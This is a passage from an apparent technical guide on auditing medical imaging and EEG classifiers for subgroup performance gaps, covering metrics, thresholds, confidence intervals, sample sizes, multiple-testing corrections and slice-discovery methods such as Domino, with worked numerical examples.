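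*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what this kind of audit needs. One research team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has items on the make and model of recording devices, the severity of disease, and other diagnoses among patients without the target disease. Another item covers variation in accuracy, where researchers are expected to separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. Researchers need to report bias assessments only "if undertaken", and the team left that line blank.

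Lekadir and colleagues give advice on building and testing the tool as well as on reporting. They "highly recommend" identifying possible sources of bias and data variation early, and testing for bias in any tool meant for clinical use. But they only "recommend" collecting the details about patients and recordings that this test requires, and they ask for the test only when those details are available. A developer who never collected them could therefore follow much of the guideline without comparing any subgroups.

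The STANDING Together recommendations are the most demanding on this point. Alderman and colleagues ask evaluators to name at-risk groups in advance and compare each group's results with the overall result and with those of the other groups. If there are no data for a group, the evaluator should explain why. The at-risk groups are groups of people, so an evaluator who used only this document might not think to compare performance across X-ray views or electrode layouts.

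Manufacturers have often published far less than any of these documents call for. In the review of FDA-approved devices that Bissoto and colleagues cite, manufacturers provided information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of devices and on socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%. Many of those devices probably predate the guidelines.

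## Measuring performance in each subgroup

With the test cases labelled, the evaluator can measure how well the model does in each subgroup. The right metric depends on the question.

| Question about the subgroup | Metric | Needs a threshold? | Changes with prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many diseased patients does the model miss? | Sensitivity | Yes | No |
| How many healthy patients does it flag? | Specificity | Yes | No |
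| How likely is a flagged patient to have the disease? | Positive predictive value | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is a cleared patient to be free of it? | Negative predictive value | Yes | Yes |
| Do diseased patients score higher than healthy ones? | AUROC | No | No |
| Do 20% of patients who score 0.2 have the disease? | Calibration | No | Yes |

The "No" entries in the last column assume that cases are similar across subgroups. If one hospital's pneumothoraces are smaller than another's, sensitivity will differ too.

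A metric that changes with prevalence can show a gap between two subgroups even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a free statistical toolbox for subgroup audits. They therefore advise against comparing subgroups on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. In their test on images of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because cancer was more common in some than in others. AUROC did not differ significantly.

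Calibration matters when staff read the score as a risk. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that AUROC does not show whether a model over- or underestimates risk in a subgroup. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, depends on sample size, so it is a poor way to compare a small subgroup with a large one.

### Equal AUROCs and unequal misses

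Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among healthy patients and among diseased patients. The scores have no upper or lower limit, like many networks' raw outputs before they are converted to the range from 0 to 1. Every score in group B is 1 lower than in group A, and the hospital uses a threshold of 1 for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
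| Average score of healthy patients | 0 | −1 |
| Average score of diseased patients | 2 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 1 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Specificity at threshold 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

AUROC depends only on the difference between a diseased patient's score and a healthy patient's score. In both groups, that difference has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. Sensitivity depends on where the threshold falls. In group A, the threshold is one standard deviation below the average diseased score, so 84% of diseased patients score above it. In group B, the threshold equals the average diseased score, so the model misses half of the diseased patients. Lowering the threshold to 0 for group B would give it the same sensitivity and specificity as group A.

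Real models show the same pattern. Bissoto and colleagues' cardiomegaly classifier had similar AUROCs for White and Black patients (0.85 and 0.86), but its sensitivity was 0.43 for White patients and 0.60 for Black patients, and its specificity was 0.94 and 0.89, respectively.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared AUROC and false positive rates between racial groups in 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine image networks and 13 findings. Each model used one threshold for all patients. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the group with the highest rate typically had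 12 more false positives per 100 healthy images than the group with the lowest.

Subgroups with fewer false positives often had more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at that hospital, the models typically flagged 13% of healthy images and detected 50% of findings for Hispanic patients, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. But the racial differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant, because far fewer images show a given finding than lack it.

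AUROC is still useful in subgroup audits. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the AUROC gap as its main measure because it needs no threshold and prevalence may differ between groups. If one subgroup has a lower AUROC, moving the threshold cannot raise both its sensitivity and its specificity to the other subgroup's levels, and the model itself may need work. Lotfinia and colleagues found AUROC differences by age in 64 of the 117 models. But the quantum paper also states that a full clinical assessment needs sensitivity, specificity and predictive values for each subgroup at a clinically chosen threshold.

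A model can rank patients usefully but still miss every positive case at its decision threshold. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that learned to rank patients on all 14 of its labels. At the default threshold of 0.5, it never flagged 11 of the labels in 12,000 test studies, so its sensitivity for those 11 was zero.

The evaluator should use the threshold the hospital will use, not one chosen from the test results. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) picked the best threshold for each label using the test set's reference labels, and warns that the resulting sensitivities and specificities are optimistic.

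### Rare findings at two sets of thresholds

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the threshold alone can change which patients a model misses. The researchers trained one network on VinDr-CXR and another of the same design on MIMIC-CXR, and studied the rarest findings in each dataset. They then used two sets of thresholds to turn each network's scores into decisions. The first set gave the best F1 score for each finding on separate validation images. The second gave the highest sensitivity in the worst-served subgroup, provided that at least 5% of the flags were correct.

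| | VinDr-CXR, F1 thresholds | VinDr-CXR, lower thresholds | MIMIC-CXR, F1 thresholds | MIMIC-CXR, lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare findings missed, all patients | 47% | 27% | 87% | 74% |
| Missed in the worse-served sex | 51% | 16% | 91% | 80% |
| Missed in the worst-served age group | 63% | 13% | 98% | 87% |
| Rare-finding flags per 100 X-rays | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

The scores didn't change, so every metric based on ranking stayed the same while the share of missed findings fell.

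The lower thresholds also produced many false alarms. The 1,500 VinDr-CXR test images contained 56 rare findings but received about 580 flags for rare findings. Requiring at least 10% of flags to be correct, instead of 5%, cut the number of flags by more than half and raised the share of rare findings missed only from 27% to 31%. On MIMIC-CXR, the network still missed most rare findings under either requirement, so lowering the thresholds only partly solved the problem there.

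The VinDr-CXR percentages are rough because each of the five rare findings had only 3 to 19 cases. The overall rate is a plain average across findings, so three cases of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) count as much as 19 of calcification. The rates reported for individual findings imply that the network missed 9 of the 56 cases at the lower thresholds, which is 16% rather than 27%. Oddly, the worse-served sex had a lower miss rate than all patients together, probably in part because only 49% of the test images had a usable record of sex. The MIMIC-CXR results are more reliable because they come from 78,946 images with 2,889 rare findings.

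### Predictive value and prevalence

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in two subgroups of 1,000 patients each. In one subgroup, prevalence is 20%. The model flags 180 of the 200 diseased patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 69%. In the other, prevalence is 2%. The model flags 18 of the 20 diseased patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and only 16% of its flags are correct. In general:

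positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The model makes errors at the same rates in both subgroups, but staff who treat the second subgroup would see about five false alarms for every correct one. They might reasonably conclude that the model works badly for their patients.

In *Pediatric Clarity*, Gupta, Puranik and colleagues (2025) tested a children's version of the Clarity seizure program on 644 EEGs, using neurologists' readings as the reference. All four researchers work for Ceribell, which makes Clarity and funded the study. The program sounded an alarm for suspected status epilepticus when it detected seizure activity in at least 90% of any five-minute stretch. The false alarms given below for each age group are calculated from the published specificities.

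| Age | EEGs | With suspected status epilepticus | Detected | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 242 | 10 | 9 | 28 | 24% |
| 8 to 17 | 402 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 35% |
| All | 644 | 18 | 17 | 43 | 28% |

Overall specificity was 93.1%, but fewer than 30% of alarms were correct because only 2.8% of the EEGs showed suspected status epilepticus. Alarms were correct less often for younger children than for older children, even though the condition was twice as common among the younger group. The program falsely flagged 12% of younger children's EEGs that did not show the condition, compared with 4% for older children.

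### What 8 out of 8 can show

The program's sensitivity in children aged 8 to 17 was 100% (8 out of 8). A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with this result. The lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the true sensitivity at which a program would detect all eight only 2.5% of the time. Solving p⁸ = 0.025 gives p = 0.63, so the interval runs from 63% to 100%. If the true sensitivity were 70%, the program would still detect all eight about 6% of the time.

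For the younger children, the confidence interval around 9 out of 10 runs from 55% to nearly 100%, so these results can't show which age group has the higher sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the program "maintains high performance across age subgroups", but the numbers are too small to support that for sensitivity. For false alarms, the numbers are large enough to show a difference between the two groups that is unlikely to be due to chance.

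When a classifier gets all eight cases right, the simplest textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for sensitivity and specificity, runs from 68% to 100%. They also use a different method for the AUROC of groups with 50 or fewer cases, because the standard one gives unreliable intervals for groups that small.

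Even a perfect result needs 36 diseased cases before the lower end of the exact interval rises above 90%.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

The evaluator can turn the textbook formula around to plan a test:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of diseased cases, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error on either side. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05 requires n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 diseased cases. If 5% of patients in the subgroup have the disease, finding that many cases takes about 2,780 scans from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of all patients, the hospital needs about 27,800 scans in total.

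It is safer to treat 139 as a minimum. A table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating a blood test, lists 158 diseased cases for the same precision. The required number also rises as sensitivity gets closer to 0.50. An evaluator who suspects that sensitivity in a subgroup is only 0.60 needs about 369 diseased cases. Planning with the vendor's advertised 0.90 would therefore make the estimates least precise in the subgroups where sensitivity is lowest.

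The hospital in the earlier audit plan had 60 pneumothoraces without a drain. If its detector found 42 of them, the sensitivity would be 70%, with a Wilson interval from 57% to 80%. If it found 15 of the 30 small ones, the sensitivity would be 50%, with an interval from 33% to 67%. The hospital would know that the detector misses many small untreated pneumothoraces, but the share missed could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

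Measuring a difference in sensitivity between two subgroups takes more cases than measuring sensitivity in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 200 diseased cases in each subgroup, and nearly 700 if the fall is only to 0.85. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict clinical risk from patient records, reports that detecting a difference of 0.05 takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, including healthy ones, though its table suggests somewhat more. None of its 78 subgroups was that large, and the median subgroup had 308 patients.

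### Enriched test sets

Few hospitals can label 27,800 scans to study one subgroup. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) shows how inefficient random sampling is, using a simulation that isn't about medicine. In the simulation, 1% of cases belong to a subgroup that fails 15% of the time, three times the permitted rate, while other cases fail 2% of the time. The system passes 85% of audits that use 400 randomly sampled cases, and almost all audits that use 1,600. Checking the subgroup properly would take 31,200 randomly sampled cases, only about 312 of them from the subgroup.

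An evaluator can instead build an enriched test set by deliberately including more diseased cases or more cases from rare subgroups. Sutariya and Petersen built one from MIMIC-CXR that needed only 1,757 images. They aimed for 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. Enrichment makes it possible to measure performance in small subgroups, but the estimates are still imprecise. With 35 positive cases, a measured sensitivity of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.64 to 0.90.

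Enrichment leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged if the evaluator picks patients at random from the diseased and healthy groups. But if the extra cases come from a teaching collection, they may be unusually clear, which would make sensitivity look too high. Predictive values from an enriched set are misleading even when the sampling is random. In a set where half of the patients are diseased, the model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a positive predictive value of 90%, compared with 16% at a prevalence of 2%. The evaluator should recalculate predictive values from the formula above, using the subgroup's real prevalence.

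A hospital can also use two test sets. Goller, Schwarze and colleagues ran one chest X-ray system on an enriched set of 563 images, which six radiologists also read, and on 15,786 consecutive routine X-rays. A hospital can't measure sensitivity on routine images without expert labels, but it can use them to see how many flags a threshold would produce in a normal week.

### Several images from one patient

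The formulas so far assume that every case is independent. Two X-rays of the same patient usually are not, because whatever made the model miss a disease in one is often present in the other. One patient's seizures also tend to look alike. The 754 seizures in Viana and colleagues' implant study came from only ten people, so treating them as independent tests would make the interval far too narrow.

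A common approximation multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patient. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement rises from 139 diseased cases to about 348.

Lotfinia and colleagues showed that counting every image as independent can produce false differences between groups. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should then find a significant difference about 5% of the time. The test that counted every image as independent found one 52% of the time for false positive rates, 21% for sensitivity, and 13% for AUROC.

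They used the cluster bootstrap to bring these rates down to between 5% and 7%. The computer draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. It includes all of a patient's images each time it draws that patient, recalculates the metric, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, use the same method for infants who each had two eyes examined. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give formulas that replace the resampling and also help to plan the sample size. Both approaches need a reasonable number of patients, and ten would be too few.

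All of these methods require a record of which images belong to which patient. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* had to treat every image as a separate case because its dataset did not link images to patients. Keeping only one image per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen did, avoids the problem but makes the test set smaller.

### Testing many subgroups at once

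If an evaluator runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Two corrections for this are common.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 40 tests at or below 5%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm version, which gives the same guarantee but relaxes the limit slightly after each significant result.

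False discovery rate control, usually by the Benjamini–Hochberg method, allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00125, the second with 2 × 0.00125, and so on. The last p-value below its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0008, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, and the other 36 are above 0.05. Only the first is significant under the Bonferroni correction. All four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because each is below its limit (0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, respectively).

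Bonferroni suits a short, fixed list of subgroups where the evaluator wants to be confident in every reported gap, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. With 40 tests, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 takes about 410 diseased cases per subgroup, compared with about 200 without the correction. False discovery rate control is usually better for exploratory analyses, because overlooking a failure that may harm a patient is worse than spending some of a radiologist's time on a false lead. Bissoto and colleagues used Bonferroni to test for performance gaps and Benjamini–Hochberg to identify traits their subgroups had in common.

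The evaluator can also run fewer tests by comparing each subgroup with the remaining patients instead of comparing every pair of subgroups. With ten subgroups, this reduces the number of tests from 45 to ten.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the hospital's detector finds 204 of the 240 pneumothoraces with a drain (85%) and 45 of the 60 without one (75%). The p-value is about 0.07, so the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2 to 22 percentage points. The detector may be equally sensitive in both subgroups, or its sensitivity may be about 20 percentage points lower in patients without a drain.

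*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against equality but never for it. A difference is less likely to be significant in a smaller subgroup, so a developer who tested few patients from a subgroup would be more likely to report no problem. In a very small subgroup, even the worst possible result may not be significant. If a model misses 30% of cases overall and a subgroup has two cases, it would miss both by chance 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes.

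The racial comparison by Lotfinia and colleagues also has this weakness, which they acknowledge. At the hospital with the larger differences, the AUROC gap in a typical model had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, and the typical observed gap was 0.06. Their results show that false positive rates differ, but not that AUROCs are the same.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, because the evaluator assumes that the model is worse in the subgroup by more than some margin and looks for evidence against that. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the largest acceptable gap before seeing any data, then calculating the 95% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it is on the acceptable side of the margin.

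With a margin of 10 percentage points, the detector in the example fails because the gap could be as large as 22 points. If true sensitivity were 0.90 in both subgroups, the hospital would need about 142 diseased cases in each for the detector to have an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 5 points, it would need about 566. The size of the margin is a clinical judgement about how many extra missed cases are tolerable, and regulators may have their own limits.

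Non-inferiority only compares the subgroup with other patients, so a model that performs poorly for everyone can pass. The evaluator should therefore also set minimum values for the subgroup. *A Seamless Design* describes the standard method for diagnostic studies, which is to fix minimums for sensitivity and specificity in advance and require the test to exceed both. If the minimum sensitivity were 80%, the children's seizure program would fail for ages 8 to 17 despite its measured sensitivity of 100%, because the confidence interval extends down to 63%.

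### Sharing information across small subgroups

Some subgroups will always be too small to measure separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients in which nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients.

An evaluator can improve a subgroup's estimate by drawing on results from other subgroups. The simplest approach, shrinkage, moves each subgroup's result towards the overall average, and moves it further when the subgroup is small. Suppose overall sensitivity is 0.86 and the evaluator gives that average the weight of 20 extra cases. A subgroup with 2 of 5 cases detected then has an estimated sensitivity of (2 + 17.2)/(5 + 20) = 0.77, up from 0.40. A subgroup with 80 of 200 detected also starts at 0.40, but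 its estimate rises only to 0.44. In practice, evaluators usually estimate the weight from how much results vary between subgroups.

Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that estimates the effect of each trait, such as being over 80, from everyone who has it. It also includes terms for combinations of traits, but holds these close to zero unless the data support them. The estimate for older Hispanic women can then use data from all older patients, all Hispanic patients and all women. *Model-based metrics* (2021) instead models the distribution of scores in each subgroup and calculates the metrics from that. In Herlihy and colleagues' experiments, the regression was considerably more accurate than measuring each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups, and also outperformed model-based metrics.

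These methods are more accurate on average across subgroups, but they can be badly wrong about an unusual one. If the model does fail in the subgroup where it detected 2 of 5 cases, the estimate of 0.77 hides the failure. Evaluators should report the raw count beside each estimate and have a clinician look at the three missed cases.

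## Searching for failing subgroups that nobody has labelled

The measurements described so far all require someone to name a subgroup first. Petrick and colleagues say that subgroup analyses in applications to the FDA also generally require prior knowledge of which subgroups are important. An evaluator can also start with the model's errors and look for something that the patients or recordings have in common.

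### Error auditing

In an error audit, an expert reviews the cases the model got wrong and looks for a recognisable kind of case that recurs. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain problem this way, and labelled the test images for drains only afterwards.

An audit takes less work than schema completion because the expert labels only the subgroups that look suspicious. The auditor also doesn't need to have thought of drains beforehand. But the method depends on one person noticing a pattern, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues were especially worried about rare subgroups with high error rates. If a model misses all three cases of an unusual fracture, the auditor can easily overlook those three images among 200 other errors.

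The auditor should also look at correctly classified cases. If 60% of the missed pneumothoraces are on AP views, that means little when 60% of all pneumothoraces are too. In the invented example at the start, 10 of the 14 missed cases had no drain, compared with 20 of all 100 cases, and this difference suggests a problem.

### Clustering a classifier's features with k-means

Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, uses an algorithm for part of this search. Some versions search combinations of recorded traits, as in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, which FDA staff co-wrote. These versions cannot find unrecorded traits, so others group the images themselves.

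In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on test images that all had the same label, such as pneumothorax:

1. For each image, take the list of numbers (the features) that the network computes just before its final score.
2. Sort the images into k clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It places k centres among the features, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters settle. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
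3. For each k, ignore clusters of 100 images or fewer. Among the rest, pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.

An expert then compares the high-error cluster with the low-error one. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two sets would probably notice the difference.

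However, the high-error cluster may not contain most of the failing subgroup. Drains appeared in 80% of all the pneumothorax images. If these were the only two clusters, the high-error one would have held about 6% of the images and only a quarter of the images without a drain.

The method did not usefully separate the bone X-rays in MURA. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, and degenerative disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively. Degenerative disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases overall, so most of those cases were apparently outside both clusters. An evaluator who relied on this search would have missed the widest AUROC gap in the study.

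### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented a method that many later researchers have built on. It has three steps.

A model separate from the classifier being tested turns each image or EEG into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs have similar numbers. The researchers used models trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures. For X-rays and EEGs, they trained their own models on examples paired with doctors' reports. The program compresses long embeddings to 128 numbers.

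**Clustering.** A mixture model assumes that each case comes from one of several clusters, and that each cluster has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. The program looks for the clusters that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | Numbers for the cases and the clusters |
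| P(Sⱼ) | Share of all cases that belong to cluster j |
| zᵢ | Embedding of case i, assumed to be normally distributed within each cluster |
| yᵢ | Reference label of case i |
| ŷᵢ | Classifier's prediction for case i |
| γ | Weight given to labels and predictions relative to the embedding |
| φ | All the quantities the program estimates: each cluster's share, the mean and spread of its embeddings, and its mixes of labels and predictions |

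The program models 25 clusters and returns those whose labels and predictions disagree most. Including both labels and predictions in the clustering tends to produce clusters that each contain one type of error, such as all false negatives.

A low weight γ produces clusters of similar images on which the classifier may do perfectly well, while a high γ produces clusters with many errors that may have nothing else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which is a strong setting. Suppose the classifier flagged 90% of the images in one cluster and 10% in another. For a flagged image, the prediction term favours the first cluster by 9 to 1 when γ is 1, and by 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, when γ is 10. The embedding term can favour a cluster just as strongly because it combines up to 256 numbers, so a small γ might have no effect.

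To describe a cluster, the program averages its embeddings and subtracts the average embedding for the cluster's most common class, which leaves whatever is distinctive about the cluster. It then searches a large collection of phrases for the one whose embedding matches best. For X-rays and EEGs, the phrases came from doctors' reports.

To test Domino, the researchers built 1,235 cases in which a classifier did badly on a known subgroup. They caused the failures by making the subgroup rare, mislabelling some of it, or tying the label to a spurious cue. Of these cases, 984 used everyday photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used EEG clips. Domino identified the failing subgroup in 36% of the 1,235 cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

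The EEG results are encouraging but limited. In tests with simulated predictions, about 70% of the ten top-ranked clips in the best-matching cluster belonged to the failing subgroup. In three examples with real seizure classifiers, the failing subgroup was young patients, and Domino's descriptions came from reports that mentioned a young age. The researchers chose these examples for display and measured the accuracy of the descriptions only on photographs.

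Simply sorting cases into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives worked better than Domino's mixture model for finding spurious cues. If a classifier relies heavily on drains to detect pneumothorax, most of the cases it misses will be images without a drain, so the false negatives already group those images together. An expert can therefore find strong spurious cues with an ordinary error audit. Domino's advantage was clearest for rare subgroups.

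Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that the classifier's own features were the worst for finding rare and mislabelled subgroups but competitive for finding those tied to spurious cues, probably because a classifier that uses a cue has to represent it. This may explain why, in the 2019 results, k-means on the classifier's features picked out the drains but not the poorly labelled worn joints.

### Fifteen clusters of chest X-rays

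Bissoto and colleagues tested a simplified version of Domino on their cardiomegaly classifier. They clustered images using only CLIP embeddings and the classifier's predictions, leaving out the reference labels so that a hospital could use the method on new, unlabelled images. They fitted 15 clusters, named A0 to A14, on 22,263 validation images and assigned the 22,281 test images to them. Each cluster contained between 223 and 4,354 test images.

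To describe each cluster, they compared every recorded trait between its images and the remaining images, and kept differences that were both statistically significant and reasonably large. The table shows seven of the 15.

| Cluster | What its images share | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | – | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | High scores | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
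| A10 | High scores, pacemakers, PA view | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | High scores, women, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A0 | Men, high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A14 | Support devices, otherwise unexplained | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| A6 | Unexplained | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A7 | PA view, otherwise unexplained | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

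Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 across subgroups defined by metadata. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters and from 0.39 to 0.60 across the metadata subgroups. In seven of the 15 clusters, sensitivity differed significantly from sensitivity on the remaining images.

The view and the presence of support devices such as tubes explained the clusters best, while age, sex and race explained little. Seven descriptions include the word "unknown", and for A6 no recorded trait stood out. Some clusters with similar descriptions performed differently. A1 and A13 both consist of side-on images, but their accuracies were 0.91 and 0.85. Bissoto and colleagues suggest having experts examine such clusters for a trait that nobody recorded.

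Since nobody knows the true subgroups in real data, the discovery method was also tested on X-rays altered with two artefacts, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in the corner. Each artefact appeared with 80% probability on images with cardiomegaly and 20% on the others, so the classifier could learn to use them. In the test set, each appeared on half of the images regardless of disease. The discovery method had no information about either artefact, but it produced separate clusters for all four combinations (neither, lines only, tag only, both). The classifier's accuracy on the purest clusters was close to its accuracy on the true subgroups. An evaluator who knew only about the lines would have missed the larger accuracy gap caused by the tag.

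The check shows that the method can work when a cue is easy to see and strongly affects the classifier. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for a small pneumothorax or a slightly rotated patient, because these change the image far less than a tag does.

### How much of the gap comes from the predictions?

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that subgroup discovery reveals performance gaps that don't appear when patients are grouped by metadata. But their clusters depend partly on the classifier's predictions, so some of these gaps would appear even if the patients in a cluster had nothing else in common. If an evaluator put every flagged image into one group, the sensitivity in that group would be 100%, because the classifier flagged every diseased patient in it, and the specificity would be 0%, because it also flagged every healthy one. This would be true of any classifier, including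 one that performs equally well for all patients.

A5 looks very much like such a group, and its accuracy also fits. The classifier's overall sensitivity, specificity and accuracy imply that about 15% of the test images show cardiomegaly, as do about 58% of the flagged images. A group of all flagged images would therefore have an accuracy of about 0.58, close to A5's 0.61, so A5's low accuracy mostly reflects the classifier's positive predictive value.

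Without A5, the accuracies range from 0.76 to 0.92, about as wide as the range for metadata subgroups. The next two lowest, A10 and A9, are also defined partly by high scores, and leaving them out too narrows the range to 0.83–0.92.

Bissoto and colleagues argue that prevalence alone cannot explain the differences, because sensitivity and AUROC differ too. But selecting images by score changes both. Nearly all the scores within A5 are high, which leaves less room for diseased images to score above healthy ones and should therefore lower AUROC. Moving detected cases into A5 also lowers sensitivity elsewhere. A5's confidence interval suggests that it has roughly 1,000 images. Removing that many would reduce sensitivity in the remaining images from 0.47 to about 0.35, without any change in the classifier.

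When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, the other clusters changed considerably. Four were now linked to lung disease, and none to body mass index. But a cluster defined by high scores appeared again, with the same accuracy (0.61) and AUROC (0.67). One would expect this if the predictions, not the content of the images, had produced the cluster.

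*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier paper by the same group (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar result. The gaps between clusters grew as the researchers raised γ. They chose a value just before the clusters became much less coherent, which was 10 for chest X-rays and 50 for photographs of skin lesions. One skin cluster had 721 benign lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%. The classifier must have called nearly all of the benign lesions malignant, so this is another cluster of flagged images, though it could still be worth having a dermatologist check whether they look alike.

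The cluster descriptions also need checking. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that men with a high body mass index could be sent for manual assessment, because sensitivity in cluster A0 was only 0.10. But their metadata table gives a sensitivity of 0.47 for patients with an index above 40 and 0.48 for men, almost the same as for everyone. They suggest the same for older patients because a BiomedCLIP cluster had a sensitivity of 0.17, but sensitivity in all patients over 60 was 0.45. These comparisons are inexact, since the table has no row for men with a high index or for the very old. They still suggest that the missed cases from these groups were concentrated in the clusters, and that the classifier misses a much smaller share of cases in the groups as a whole.

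The pacemaker finding is more convincing. The clustering did not use pacemakers directly, and a cluster with pacemakers, PA views and high scores appeared with both CLIP and BiomedCLIP. But A10's AUROC of 0.87 is no lower than the overall figure, so the classifier ranks patients in this cluster at least as well as it ranks patients overall. The cluster's higher scores may also be partly justified, because people with pacemakers have heart disease and may be more likely to have an enlarged heart.

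Bissoto and colleagues then retrained the classifier using only A10 membership to group the images, giving extra weight to whichever group had the larger error. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. The pacemaker labels came from an existing set that covered only 200 of the test images, so the 95% margin of error on each figure is at least 6 percentage points and the improvement could easily be chance. They also reported no comparison with retraining using an arbitrary group of high-scoring images, which might have helped just as much.

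### Clustering on image frequencies

One way to avoid the circularity is to cluster without using the predictions. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) did this in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, with a method that also ignores anatomy. All three work for AZmed, which sells X-ray software.

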